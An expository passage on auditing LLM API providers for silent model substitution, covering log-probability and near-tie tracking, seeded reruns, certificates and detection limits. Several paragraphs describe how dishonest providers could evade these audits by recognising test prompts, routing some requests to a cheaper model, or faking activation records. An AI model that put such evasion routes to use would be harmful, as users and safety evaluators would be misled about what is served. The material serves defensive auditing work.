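An auditor without a copy of the model can still check whether a service has changed by comparing its current outputs with earlier ones. Log-probabilities make this inexpensive because they reveal small shifts that would rarely change a sampled token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one output token with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Numerical noise makes these values vary slightly between runs, so the researchers average them over several requests. They then compare the averages from two periods, using a permutation test to judge whether the difference is larger than noise would produce.

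Log-probability tracking was tested on 290 altered versions of five small models. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a test gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, and the MMD test reached 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, running log-probability tracking every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

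The researchers tracked 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. None of the four providers they asked confirmed a change, although one said it made changes regularly. The method works only where a provider reveals log-probabilities. On the marketplace OpenRouter, 23% of the services the researchers could reach did so.

For the other services, Chauvin and colleagues looked for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, numerical noise makes the service return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that only one of the tokens still appears. Five such prompts with three responses each gave an AUC of 0.9. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, they detected lasting changes in eight. One provider, Together AI, confirmed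 in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. A provider that made its inference deterministic would remove the noise this method relies on and make such tracking harder.

### Rerunning the model with the same seed

An auditor who knows the random seed as well as the model and settings can predict nearly every token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check individual responses. The seed fixes the random numbers that the software adds to the logits before picking the token with the highest total, as in SGLang's deterministic mode. The auditor runs the prompt and the finished response through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, adds the same random numbers, and finds the token the copy would have picked at each position.

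If the tokens match, the score for that position is zero, as it is for more than 98% of tokens when the service is honest. Otherwise, the score is the difference between the two tokens' totals in the trusted copy. For example, if the copy's choice has a total of 5.20 and the service's token has 5.17, the gap of 0.03 could easily be rounding error. If the service's token instead has 2.80, the gap of 2.40 is much harder to explain. The auditor caps the largest gaps so that a few outliers do not dominate, then averages the scores over many tokens.

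The table shows the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of three models to check, with an allowance for honest differences between types of GPU.

| Departure from the claimed settings | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model weights in 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored attention values in 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

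The AUC for 4-bit weights passed 0.999 at 300 tokens, less than a page of text. The small temperature change remained hard to detect because it rarely changes which token is chosen, and when it does, the gap between the two tokens is small. On identical hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. A simpler test based on average surprise needs no seed, but a provider could defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average matched.

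If the provider also sends compressed records of the model's internal activations, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. However, those records show only that the genuine model processed the text, not that it generated the text. A provider could generate the text some other way and then run the genuine model on it to produce the records.

Greedy decoding needs no seed, so Karvonen and colleagues used it to check five public services for Llama 3.1 8B. Groq and Silicon Flow closely matched the precision they advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this kind of check by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

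### The access each method needs

| Method | What the service must provide | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Several responses per prompt | Responses from a reference |
| Rank test | One response per prompt | The model's weights |
| Count of surprising responses | One response per prompt | The model's weights |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities for one token | Earlier measurements of the service |
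| Tracking of near ties | One token at temperature zero | Earlier measurements of the service |
| Rerun with the same seed | The response, seed and sampling method | The model's weights |

Outsiders can therefore compare a closed model only with its own earlier outputs, unless the developer supplies reference responses. This comparison can still help a safety evaluator, who can record a baseline on the day of the safety test and repeat the measurement later. It would not reveal whether the provider had substituted another model before that day.

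### Certificates over a set of prompts

An auditor can also measure a served model's behavior without comparing it to a reference. The auditor defines a random procedure for writing prompts, draws prompts from it, judges the responses and calculates a confidence interval for the rate of the behavior. Researchers call the result a certificate and have developed certificates for bias and harmful conversations.

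To certify bias, for example, the procedure could generate sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, and the judge would compare the answers within each set. If the judge flags 20 of 500 independent sets, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of bias is about 2.5% to 6.1%. For conversations, the procedure also needs a way to choose the follow-up messages, and each whole conversation counts as one sample.

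The guarantee covers only the average over the prompts the procedure can write. As with a deployment rate, this average can be low even if the model always fails on a particular prompt.

A certificate also applies only to the version the auditor tested. Since tracking takes far fewer resources than certification, an auditor could monitor the service every hour and renew the certificate when tracking detects a change.

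### Differences that matter for safety

Many detectable differences have nothing to do with safety. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test rejected one Mistral service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each response. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. Even when models really do differ, it is hard to predict the effects from the size of the difference. In the 2024 audit, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a programming test. A developer who learns that a service differs from the tested model still has to rerun the safety tests to find out whether the service is less safe.

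A model can pass the test despite a serious change. Suppose the probability of a harmful response to one prompt rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and nothing else changes. The two output distributions for that prompt differ by about 0.1% of their total probability. If the auditor samples 250 responses to it, a test based on the text alone can have no more than about 27% power at a 5% false alarm rate. If the auditor uses only other prompts, the power is 5%, because the two distributions are identical for those prompts.

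In practice, changing a model's weights usually affects its outputs on unrelated prompts too. Gao and colleagues could detect training on computer code from how a model continued Wikipedia articles, and log-probability tracking detected a single step of extra training in some models. These results make it less likely that a retrained model would pass a sensitive test on ordinary prompts.

That reasoning does not apply to a rule outside the model, such as one that sends certain requests to a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also warn that dishonest providers could recognize test prompts or mix responses from two models. If a share e of requests goes to the substitute and each of its responses has a chance q of revealing it, an auditor needs about ln(1/d) / (e × q) requests to reduce the chance of missing the substitution to d. Zhang, Zhang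 and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use this formula to plan audits. With q = 20% and d = 5%, an auditor needs about 150 requests if the substitute handles 10% of them, and about 150,000 if it handles one in 10,000.

An auditor concerned about a particular harm should include prompts that could cause it, worded like ordinary requests. A regulator with access to the weights, the provider's logs and the recorded seeds could also rerun a random sample of real responses. Even if this exposed every altered response in the sample, the regulator would need to rerun about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of finding a change that affects one in 10,000.
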